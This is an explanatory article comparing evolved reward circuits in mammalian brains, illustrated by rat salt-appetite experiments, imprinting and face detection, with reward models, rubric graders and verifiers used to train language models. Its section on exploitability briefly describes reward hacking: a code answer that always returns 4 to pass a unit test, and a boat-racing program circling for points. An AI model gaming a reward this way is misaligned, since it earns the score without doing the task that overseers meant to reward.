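# Evolved reward circuits and learned reward models as sources of training signal

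## What a training signal is in a brain and in a language model

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a score, and changes so that behaviors that scored well become more likely. Psychologists developed the idea by studying animals, computer scientists turned it into algorithms in the 1980s, and companies that make chat assistants now use it to shape how their language models answer. The score is usually called a reward. "Training signal" is a broader term for any quantity that changes a learner so that some behaviors become more likely.

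In a mammal, circuits that natural selection built in the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep beneath the cortex, compute most of the basic reward. To produce the score used to train a language model, engineers train a second network to imitate human judgments, have another language model grade the answers, or write a program that checks them.

### Reward, policy and value

A reward function is the rule or circuit that turns a situation or an output into a reward. The policy is the part of the learner that chooses actions. The value function is a learned estimate of future reward, which is easy to confuse with reward itself. When AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, plays chess, its reward function is a simple rule that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss once the game ends. Its value function scores every position during the game, and those scores change as the program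 trains.

In most accounts learning depends on surprise more than on reward as such:

reward prediction error = reward received − reward expected

A monkey that expects two drops of juice and gets three has an error of 3 − 2 = +1, and whatever came before the juice gains value. If it gets two drops, the error is 0 and the monkey learns nothing. If it gets no juice, the error is −2.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the refinement that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, temporal difference learning. It lets a learner use its own estimates in the long gaps between rewards:

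error = reward now + γ × (value of the next state) − (value of the present state)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the estimated value jumps from one moment to the next, the earlier moment was worth more than the learner had assumed, so the learner raises its estimate for that moment even though no reward has arrived yet.

### Two parts of a brain

In *Two subsystems*, the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) sorts brain tissue by whether it starts life with useful contents. He argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts without them. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and layout are innate, but its adjustable parameters begin at random and its early output is useless. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering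 subsystem. It holds species-specific rules that the genome lays down, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or producing hunger and starting to reward the cortex for getting food when undernourished. On this account, a human cortex and a squirrel cortex run similar learning algorithms and learn different skills largely because they get reward for different things.

Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing because the cortex learns its patterns after birth, so genes can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent a given pattern. For example, a dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field often means a diving bird, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them flee from such a shape. That circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, so the detector has to be somewhere with fixed wiring. It is in the superior colliculus, a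 visual structure in the midbrain. Taste also has a processing area outside the cortex, in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem.

By the same argument, the steering subsystem can respond to sweetness, pain or a looming shape, but it has no innate detector for debt, exam grades or soy sauce. These things motivate people only because learned predictors come to link them with innate responses.

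Byrnes rejects Paul MacLean's "triune brain" theory, which this picture may resemble, along with its account of how the brain evolved. That theory places a reptilian core under a mammalian layer under a thinking cortex. The earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had both a simple learner and something to steer it, and he suspects that fruit flies have versions of both.

### How good the evidence is

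The most cited physical evidence comes from atlases of cell types. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sequenced the RNA in about 4.4 million nuclei from 92 locations in 55 mice. They kept splitting the nuclei into groups as long as the new groups differed by at least three marker genes, and ended with 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neurons. They then counted the cell types needed to account for 95% of the mapped spots in each region. The midbrain needed the most, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. The cortex needed relatively few, despite its size.

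Chen and Macosko (2026) build on this in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. They propose that the learning subsystem grows by replicating existing cell types, so doubling its neurons raises the number of types by much less than double. The steering subsystem, they propose, grows by adding types, because each innate job needs its own circuitry. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in sequence while adjusting to breathing.

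Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it is less independent of Byrnes than it may look. Both authors worked on the atlas, and they thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing. The underlying counts are better supported. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about 4 million mouse cells by a different procedure and got 5,322 clusters. A later comparison, *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, reported a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two atlases' cluster counts per region, even though the teams sampled the regions in different proportions.

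The atlases fit the theory less well on how distinct the cell types are. Chen and Macosko describe steering cells as highly discrete and bespoke, but Yao and colleagues report that the lower, ventral part of the brain has more neuron types than the dorsal part, and that the dorsal types differ more sharply from one another.

Having many innate cell types doesn't mean the brain has an elaborate reward function, because many of those cells run breathing, swallowing and posture, and have nothing to do with teaching the cortex. The stimulation experiments that Chen and Macosko collect are better evidence of such a function. Activating particular cell groups in rodents produces thirst, air hunger, itch or nausea, and electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients has caused despair and shame.

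Critics challenge the division itself on two main points, one of which is the claim that the cortex begins at random. Some developmental psychologists, including Elizabeth Spelke, hold that infants start out with systems for representing objects, agents and number, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Cell counts cannot settle this, since two patches of cortex with identical cell types may still differ in their inborn wiring. Byrnes's own version allows innate architecture and innate learning settings, and a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk grants that the cortex's abilities come partly from structure already in place. The disagreement is therefore over how much of the cortex's structure is innate, and nobody has a good estimate.

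The hypothalamus also changes with experience. In *Short-Term Enrichment Makes Male Rats More Attractive*, Mitra and Sapolsky (2012) gave rats 14 days in enriched surroundings. The rats then avoided a predator's odor more strongly than controls did, and they had a larger rise in the stress hormone corticosterone and altered neurons in the hypothalamus. The more recent *Micro and macro structural brain plastic changes induced by sexual experience* reports structural changes across the rat brain's social behavior network after mating. Chen and Macosko accept this kind of plasticity. They compare it to changing the variables in a program, as when puberty, body fat or social rank alters the strength of a drive, and contrast it with the wholesale rewriting that happens in cortex. The rat results seem compatible with that, since they show an innate response growing stronger or weaker rather than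 the hypothalamus learning a new concept.

### Dopamine as the carrier

Dopamine is the main candidate for carrying reward signals to the parts of the brain that learn from them. Dudhabhate and Costa recount the 1997 paper in which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that 55 to 80% of the midbrain dopamine neurons recorded in macaques behaved almost exactly like a reward prediction error. The neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. Their firing did not change after a fully expected reward, and it fell when an expected reward was missing. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, the burst starts within 100 milliseconds and can triple the firing rate, but the resting rate is only 3 to 5 impulses a second, so firing has little room to fall when an outcome is worse than expected.

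In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin found that once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first. The rat already expects the outcome, so subtracting the expected outcome from the actual one leaves an error of zero. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues later used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons in such a setup, and the rats did learn about the second cue. This is causal evidence that dopamine can act as the error signal.

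Dopamine also carries signals other than reward prediction error. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine tracked how unpredictable the mouse's own movement was and barely responded to reward. The signal faded as the mice learned, and rose again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Stimulating dopamine there made mice repeat the choice they had just made. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports prediction errors about neutral cues at sites that also carry the classic reward error.

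*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the standard learning rule. Mice that got a tone and sugar water about every 60 seconds needed about 94 pairings to learn the link, while mice with 600-second gaps needed about 9, so both groups took about the same total time. Standard temporal difference models treat the learning rate as a free setting and do not predict this pattern. This is a serious problem for the textbook equation, but it matters less for the division into learner and steerer, which depends on where the basic reward comes from and could survive a different account of how the striatum uses that reward.

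### Reward for a language model

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This already provides a training signal, but one based on text rather than on the model's conduct. By the end, the network has internal representations of soy sauce, debt, Python and politeness, and can continue a document in almost any voice. Reward comes afterwards and mainly changes which of the possible continuations the model tends to write, though reward on problems with checkable answers can also improve its reasoning.

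Chen and Macosko emphasize the order in which concepts and reward arise. A brain's reward circuits work from birth, while the cortex is still forming its concepts, whereas a language model learns concepts first and reward is, in their words, "imposed post hoc". They suspect that alignment is hard because engineers give powerful learners a far less detailed objective than evolution gave animals, but they offer no experimental evidence for this. Learning concepts first also has an advantage they do not dwell on, because a language model used as the source of reward can respond directly to honesty or rudeness, without a learned predictor in between.

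Three sources of reward are in common use.

A **reward model** is a neural network trained, usually on human comparisons, to score outputs. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network assigns each answer a score r, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

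When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first scores 1 point higher and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

An **LLM grader** is a language model that judges outputs, often against a **rubric**, a list of weighted written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

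r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

where c₁ to c_K are the criteria, each w is a weight, and each s is the score on one criterion. They count it as an advantage that a person can trace a low total to the criterion that caused it. They also warn that a rubric is a piece of prose, so its wording and format can move the scores.

A **verifier** is a program, such as a unit test, an answer matcher or a proof checker, that checks an output. The simplest verifier gives a reward of r = 1 if the output passes every check and r = 0 otherwise.

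The sources mix freely, and a rubric may hand one of its criteria to a verifier. Whatever produces the reward, the trainer typically maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it began, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is included because optimizing too hard for an imperfect score eventually makes the answers worse. Many trainers also sample several answers to one prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This is again received reward minus expected reward, with the average as the expected reward.

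### One answer under all three

In an invented example, a user asks a language model for a Python function that averages a list of numbers, with a note on what it does with an empty list. The model answers with `def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)` and the sentence "Returns the average of the list." The function works on ordinary lists but crashes on an empty one, which the answer does not mention.

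Suppose a reward model scores this answer 1.2 and another answer, which handles the empty list and explains how, 2.2. Only the difference between the scores is meaningful, and a difference of 1 is a prediction that raters will prefer the second answer 73% of the time.

A rubric might run as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average for ordinary lists | 5 | 1 | 5 |
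| States what happens with an empty list | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Readable code | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 7 out of 10, or 0.7 after dividing by the weights.

If a language model is asked to write a `mean` function, its code might get a reward of 1 for passing a unit test that checks whether `mean([2, 4, 6])` equals 4. A function that always returns 4 would also get the full reward. If the code must also pass a second test that expects `None` for an empty list, code that passes only the first test gets 0.

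### Three yardsticks

That last function shows why a reward must be evaluated as well as computed. **Robustness** is whether the signal still tracks what it should in new situations. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. The two used to coincide, but they drift apart as the climate warms. The caribou's timing mechanism still works, but day length no longer tracks when their food grows.

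**Exploitability** is how easily the signal can be triggered without the result it is meant to reward, and by whom. The learner itself may find a shortcut, like the boat-racing program that earned more points by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race. An outsider may also exploit the signal, as food companies do when they sell refined sugar to people whose appetite evolved when calories were scarcer.

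The last point of comparison is **the kinds of goals a signal can instill**. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which form when drives act on learned concepts. One drive can therefore lead to many different goals. Some signals may instill no goal at all. The dopamine that Greenstreet and colleagues recorded in the tail of the striatum strengthens whatever the mouse habitually does after a given sound, whether or not that action is rewarded.

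## Salt appetite as a reward tied to the state of the body

A drive that an animal has never needed can still redirect its behavior the first time the need arises. Laboratory rats eat so much sodium that they almost never run short of it. An experimenter can therefore make them sodium-deficient for the first time and see what they want before they can learn anything about that state.

### Two experiments

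Kent Berridge's group at the University of Michigan ran two versions of this experiment. *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) describes one of them. Rats learned that one tone came before a salt solution three times as strong as seawater, another came before sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The team recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain that passes on signals from the reward circuits. At first the neurons fired strongly to the sugar tone but not to the salt tone. The team then gave the rats two drugs that bring on salt appetite overnight, and played the tones again without delivering any salt. The neurons now fired to the salt tone at least as much as to the sugar tone, while their response to the other two tones did not rise.

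Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used metal levers as cues so they could also watch the rats' behavior. A lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a 9% salt solution ran into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. Over at least 50 pairings, twelve rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

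The researchers then injected the rats with furosemide, a diuretic that makes the kidneys shed sodium, and deoxycorticosterone, which imitates a hormone released when sodium is low. The next day they presented the levers alone. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever had come out. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before and the rats still ignored the third, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. More than 80% of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws at the salt lever, as rats do when something tastes good.

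Robinson and Berridge then turned the salt back on. The rats showed 40 times as many signs of enjoying it as on any earlier day, and less than half as much disgust. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. That night they drank 20.67 ml of a 3% salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost part of its appeal, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution since the test day.

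The sample was only twelve rats, but the change was large and nearly every rat showed it. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive.

The brain measurements are weaker evidence. The researchers stained the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. Rats that saw the salt lever while depleted had 1,700% more Fos than normal rats in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum that receives dopamine. The increase was more than 600% in the front of the ventral pallidum and more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the midbrain's dopamine neurons. Depletion without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places. The 21 rats were split into four groups, so each group was very small, and the discussion section reports increases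 of "up to 10-fold", which does not match 1,700%. The paper also lists no group that saw the lever in a normal state.

The 2009 recordings do cover that last condition. They also have the advantage that the cue was a tone, which a rat cannot walk up to, so the firing was not a by-product of approaching the cue (Dayan and Berridge, 2014, *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*).

### How a lack of salt reaches the brain

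When sodium runs low, blood levels of the hormones aldosterone and angiotensin II rise. In Robinson and Berridge's summary, aldosterone acts on neurons in and around the central amygdala, and in the nucleus of the solitary tract in the lower brainstem. Angiotensin II acts on the subfornical organ, a small structure also involved in thirst, and on parts of the lower forebrain.

The nucleus of the solitary tract is also where taste signals first enter the brain, so it receives information about both need and taste. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) lists it among the areas where salt appetite changes the response to sodium, along with the parabrachial nucleus, the striatum and the dopamine system. Earlier work suggests that the two signals roughly add together and that losing either one impairs the appetite.

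Dopamine's role here is less clear than Berridge's theory suggests. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the response of midbrain dopamine neurons to salt depended on the animal's sodium balance, and that shutting down the nucleus accumbens weakened the motivation for salt. But blocking the dopamine receptors there changed how much water the animals drank without changing their salt appetite. How strongly a cue attracts an animal could still depend on dopamine more than the appetite itself does.

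Other needs affect pleasure in a similar way. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review by Berridge, uses the term alliesthesia for the way food becomes more pleasant when we are hungry, water when we are thirsty and warmth when we are cold.

### Reward as distance from a set point

In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this pattern into a formula. In their homeostatic account, the body has a set point for each thing it regulates, and reward is the reduction in distance from that point:

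reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10, one unit of food raises the level by 1, and distance is the square of the gap between the level and the set point.

| Level before eating | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same unit of food gives a reward of 11 to a hungry animal, 1 to a nearly full one, and −1 to a full one. Eating from a level of 4 up to 10 gives a total reward of 11 + 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 36, which is the maximum.

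The formula also prevents an animal from earning more reward by starving itself and then eating again. Falling from 10 to 4 gives a reward of −36, and recovering to 10 gives +36. If later rewards count for less, the animal ends up worse off, because the loss comes first. The boat-racing program that circled for power-ups could keep gaining because its reward had no matching loss.

The formula treats a strong dose of salt as a penalty for a rat near its sodium set point and as a reward for a depleted rat. The 2023 study built this kind of drive function into a simulated learner to explain how dopamine responses to salt vary with need. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) also makes an outcome's value depend on bodily state, and lets that value become negative when the animal gets too much.

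Salt takes time to get from the gut into the blood, so a reward that depended on a change in sodium level would come late. The brain therefore has to use taste as an early estimate of what the salt will do. That estimate can be wrong, which is one weakness that processed food can exploit.

Byrnes accepts that homeostatic circuits contribute to the reward signal, but he doubts that reward in general is the correction of an error. In *Re SMTM*, a reply to a theory that treats the whole brain as a set of feedback loops, he argues that one can describe any pleasure this way, but that the description explains nothing about why people enjoy a beautiful view or a joke.

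He also doubts that the circuits contain a clean set point. His example is a group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, and hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output raises pain tolerance, cuts heat production and makes eating more attractive. This is feedback, but no single number in it corresponds to the 10 in the table. The formula therefore summarizes what the circuits achieve better than it describes how they do it.

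### Why the rats went to the lever

The homeostatic formula explains why the taste of salt changed from bad to good, but not why the rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt while depleted. A learner that only stores a value for each cue, as in standard temporal difference learning, would have kept avoiding the lever. The lever's stored value was strongly negative and would have risen only after the rat tasted salt in the depleted state. Some part of the brain must have combined knowledge of what the lever led to with the current state of the body.

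Berridge's answer is to separate "wanting" from learned value. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, write this, for a single cue that reverses from bad to good, as

wanting = learned value + log κ

κ stands for the state of the body, and each appetite has its own κ that applies to its own cues. Wanting equals a cue's learned value plus the natural logarithm of κ, so when κ is 1, wanting equals the learned value. In the simulation, a salt cue settles at a learned value of about −1.3. If depletion raises κ to 5, the logarithm adds 1.6 and wanting rises to about +0.3. Multiplying the learned value by 5 instead would have made the cue more repellent. Multiplying by a negative number would have reversed the ranking of different salt solutions, making the most unpleasant one the most desirable.

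The formula fits the reversal, but it doesn't fix κ in advance, and a large enough κ can reverse the value of any cue. Taken literally, the formula also implies that a barely trained salt cue, with a learned value near zero, would attract a depleted rat more than a well-trained cue would.

Planning, another candidate explanation, has trouble accounting for the rats' response. A rat might know that the lever leads to salt and that it needs salt. But as Dayan and Berridge explain, a planner estimates the worth of an imagined outcome from its memories of that outcome, and these rats remembered intense salt only as disgusting. Dayan and Berridge still call the response "model-based", in a broader sense than planning, because it draws on a memory of what the lever predicts, the saltiness itself, and not on a stored record of how bad that used to be.

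A planner could avoid the problem if it could run the brain's real reward circuits on imagined events. Byrnes argued against this possibility in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), a post he has since marked as outdated. The real calculation involves thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and several brain regions, and he could not see how a brain would run all of that for an imagined event.

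*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) gives his current view. During training, a learned predictor comes to signal that a salty taste is about to arrive, and it sends the same signal whether or not the rat needs salt. The steering subsystem has an innate rule, roughly "if I am short of salt and salt is coming, then this is good", and salt depletion changes the rule's output. Because the rule is innate, the rat doesn't have to learn that salt is good when its sodium is low.

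Several older experiments help to separate these accounts. In one that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did favor the lever. So a change in what an animal needs doesn't automatically update everything it has learned about how to get it.

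Byrnes attributes the difference mainly to timing. In the salt experiment the solution arrived the instant the lever withdrew, whereas in the thirst experiment the rat had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictors of specific bodily events, such as a taste or nausea, respond only to what is seconds away, while the brain's general estimate of how well things are going extends much further into the future.

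A 1992 result from Balleine supports Byrnes. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever after they were full, but they did not open the flap to the food, so their behavior adjusted only at the last step. Byrnes added in January 2026 that he had oversimplified, since some bodily predictions in humans seem to reach further than this.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas is evidence against planning. Rats were trained in a cage with saltwater behind one door and plain water behind the other. For some rats, a lever opened the saltwater door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the plain water door instead. When the researchers made the rats salt-deficient and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. If the rats had been planning how to get salt, those whose lever had opened the saltwater door should have pressed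 more. Salt depletion and the amount of saltwater tasted in training did both affect how much the rats pressed. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself had come to predict salt, and that the innate rule then encouraged whatever the rat was thinking of doing.

Berridge's account can also explain the equal pressing, by treating the cage as the cue. The effect of extra saltwater fits Byrnes's account better, because more tasting should strengthen the prediction of salt, whereas in the literal κ formula more bad experience makes the cue less attractive. This is only weak evidence against Berridge, because rats that walk over to drink saltwater may not have found it disgusting. Described in words, the two accounts are similar, since both say that the brain transforms a sensory memory of saltiness. They differ mostly on whether this happens in the forebrain's reward circuits, as Robinson and Berridge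 say, or through an innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem, as Byrnes says, and Fos counts cannot settle that.

Byrnes also raises an alternative to his own account. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their feed was probably a little salty. They could then have learned that salt is good when sodium is low, and generalized from that to the lever. He thinks this is less likely, but nobody can rule it out without knowing more about the rats' earlier lives.

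### A goal that changes without retraining

A change in the rats' sodium level, with no change in their training, led them to gnaw the lever they had avoided the day before. This change in their goal partly reversed within days.

The reward used to train a language model has no counterpart to the body's sodium level. A reward model gives the same answer the same score however much reward the language model has already collected, and a higher score is always better. A unit test gives at most 1 per answer, but the next correct answer also earns 1.

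Subtracting the group's average reward leaves 0 once every sampled answer passes, so the policy stops changing. This is closer to the case of the monkey that expected two drops of juice and got two, though it can look like satiation. Passing is still worth 1, and the pressure to pass returns if the model begins to fail. In the table, by contrast, food has negative value for an animal at its set point.

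An engineer could give a language model a reward with a set point, such as one that falls with the squared difference between an answer's length and 200 words. The model would gain nothing from writing ever longer answers. The target would still be fixed during training, though, and most deployed models receive no reward while they answer users, so changing the target would take new instructions or more training. A rat's sodium circuits, by contrast, operate throughout its life. The simulated learners with homeostatic rewards described above don't address this difference, since researchers built them to explain animals.

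Byrnes's 2020 post drew a design idea from the rats. An automated tool would read an AI system's internal representations, learn which of them predict some labeled event, and reward the system when the right ones are active. He said he did not know whether this was a good idea.

Anyone who can alter the signal of need can still manipulate a reward that stops when the need is met. Two injections gave Robinson and Berridge's rats a goal they had never had, and other drugs can raise wanting without any bodily need. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, rats learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. Repeated large doses of amphetamine, a further dose on the day of the test, or both increased the firing of neurons in the ventral pallidum, mainly in response to the cue just before the sugar. The response to the sugar itself did not increase comparably. Berridge's group likewise sees addiction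 as wanting that grows without a matching growth in need or pleasure.

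## How innate signals reach learned concepts in faces, imprinting and birdsong

The rule that made salt attractive to salt-depleted rats works because the nerves that carry saltiness to the brainstem run the same way in every rat. There is no such nerve for friendship or shame, which children take years to understand, yet people everywhere seem to want friends and dread shame.

### Why genes can't point to a concept

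Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes mostly can't hardwire such responses. Suppose an engineer wants an AI system to value trees. The system will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't write a program before training that will find this concept inside the network and count the trees the system believes are there. The same problem applies to genes and a brain that hasn't learned anything yet. Turner inferred that no innate circuit detects when a person is thinking about death, family, cheating on a partner or someone of higher status.

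He made an exception for direct sensation. The nerve cells that leave the retina are in predictable places, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to them and let it trigger a reward.

Evolution could get around the problem if concepts ended up in roughly the same place in every brain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said he could easily imagine evolution connecting dopamine neurons to a smell sensor, but found it "really mysterious" how it made people care about their social standing, which takes much of the brain to figure out. He suggested that genes might attach the desire to a fixed location in the cortex, then rejected the idea because some people lose half of their brain in childhood and the usual regions all end up in the remaining half. Turner had rejected it on similar grounds, since people born blind develop a very different layout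 of functional areas and still care about other people. Turner put the chance that genes directly reach thoughts of this kind at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

His critics replied that genes don't need to specify where a concept is in the brain if they can supply examples of it. An innate circuit that fires on mostly the right occasions can teach a learner which of its concepts matters. One commenter on Turner's post called this "proxy matching". Another pointed out that control systems for hunger, danger and mating evolved long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the state of the body. On that view, the thought of an armed stranger is connected to the body's alarm system from the start.

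Turner granted that he should have discussed the older control systems, but he asked what evidence there was that they give genes access to abstract ideas. He also could not think of a plausible proxy for the thought "someone is cheating me". Faces, parents and hands are easier cases because each comes with a cue simple enough for an innate circuit to detect.

### Faces

Newborn babies turn their eyes and head further to follow a simple face-like pattern than to follow the same features scrambled. They have had almost no time to learn what a face is, so many psychologists attribute this to an innate detector. The main candidate is the superior colliculus, which also detects looming shapes in mice. *A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness* (2012), a review, links the primate superior colliculus to detecting snakes and emotional faces, and suggests that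 defense and social behavior share some neural machinery in infancy.

Nobody has settled the detector's exact location. Byrnes, who relies on it heavily in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), says some or all of the calculation may happen in the neighboring parabigeminal nucleus, and he criticizes the methods of some of the studies. He expects such detectors to pick up fairly simple patterns of blobs and movement, well short of what modern image-recognition software can do.

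Even a crude detector could help the cortex without producing any reward, by turning the baby's eyes toward faces and so giving the cortex many views of faces to learn from. Research on the fear of snakes and spiders has moved in this direction, according to another commenter on Turner's post. The older theory was that people innately fear certain animals. The newer one is that people's eyes go quickly to snake-like and spider-like shapes, which makes people more likely to learn to fear these animals. The newborn experiments measure where babies look, so they can't show whether the detector also supplies a reward.

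Faces can't be the only route to social feeling either, since, as Byrnes observes, blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also doubts that people have innate reactions to micro-expressions, facial movements too brief for most people to notice. People quickly notice other things that set off innate reactions, such as a ball flying at the face or a foul smell, so he would expect them to notice micro-expressions too if these triggered reactions many times a day.

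### Imprinting

Young geese and chicks follow a large moving object that they meet soon after hatching and go on treating it as their parent. In geese, the critical period runs from about 13 to 16 hours after hatching. The object is almost always the mother, but goslings separated from her have imprinted on other animals, even on boots and boxes. According to the commenter who wrote about proxy matching, the innate circuit in chicks detects little more than something large and nearby that keeps moving. Once the chick has learned what the object looks like, it follows only its real parent or a very good imitation.

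Byrnes describes how this might happen in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*. During the critical period, a simple detector in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, fires whenever something mother-like is in view. Each time, it sends a training signal to one learned predictor, which adjusts its connections to give a high score to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the training signal stops permanently, but the predictor keeps scoring what the gosling sees. A genetically specified connection carries these scores to the steering subsystem, which uses them to reward the gosling for looking at the object it imprinted on and staying close to it.

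In this design, the genes specify when the learning happens and where the result goes, but they don't need to specify what the mother looks like or which neurons will represent her.

Byrnes thinks the circuit is plausible but has not tested it. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, he calls his ideas on imprinting "half-assed speculations" and says he has mostly not looked into the existing literature. At least one reported finding does not fit the circuit well. A reader of his series recalled early studies by Eckhard Hess in which the more young birds ran toward an object, the more strongly they imprinted on it. If the predictor learns only from what the bird sees, it is not obvious why running should matter.

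Another reader objected to permanently stopping the predictor's learning. A gosling has little time to learn its mother's calls and smell, and if the rest of its brain keeps changing, a frozen predictor may become less and less accurate. Byrnes replied that the patterns may not change that much, and that an older goose might switch to another drive, such as staying with familiar geese. He also considered letting the predictor retrain itself whenever it was more than 95% confident that it was seeing the mother. That might keep it accurate, but it might also drift until it fired at random patterns, because nothing independent would correct it.

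### From moving objects to hands and gaze

In imprinting, one innate signal teaches one thing. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, a 2012 paper by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, describes a process in which learning one thing helps to teach the next. Asterisk calls the paper a forerunner of Byrnes's theory.

The paper presents a computer model of how infants might learn to recognize hands and tell where people are looking. Both are hard for software without labeled examples, because hands change shape constantly and a shift of gaze moves only a few dark pixels. The model starts with a detector for "mover" events, in which one thing moves another. The mover is usually a hand, so the model labels that part of the image as a hand and learns from the labels what hands look like.

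The model can then use hands to learn which way eyes are looking. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so if an innate face detector draws attention to the eyes, the model can assume that they are directed at the hand and collect examples of how eyes look when they point in each direction. An infant who can follow an adult's gaze can attend to the same thing as the adult, which helps with imitation and with working out what other people know.

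In this model the innate signal is a label rather than a reward, and it can be wrong. For example, a rolling ball that knocks over a cup is also labeled a mover. The method still works as long as hands usually cause such events and the mislabeled objects don't all look alike. Because the model is software, it shows that simple cues can be enough to learn these concepts, but not that infants learn them this way.

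### The spider seen and the spider merely known to be near

Byrnes's general mechanism uses the same kind of teaching signal and adds a route by which the learned concept can set off the innate reaction. His main example is a person noticing a spider.

1. An innate detector fires at something small that skitters. It also fires at centipedes and harmless spiders, and misses dangerous spiders that sit still and look odd.
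2. The person's body becomes alert, and their eyes, head and attention turn toward the movement. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that the person had been daydreaming about Taylor Swift. The reflex drives out the daydream, so that the cortex is thinking about the spider at the moment when learning takes place.
3. A learned predictor receives signals from many parts of the cortex and tries to predict the alarm. Each time, it compares its prediction with what the innate circuits did and strengthens the connections that would have helped. Over time it comes to fire at the concept of a spider, the word "spider", cobwebs and perhaps a certain corner of the basement.
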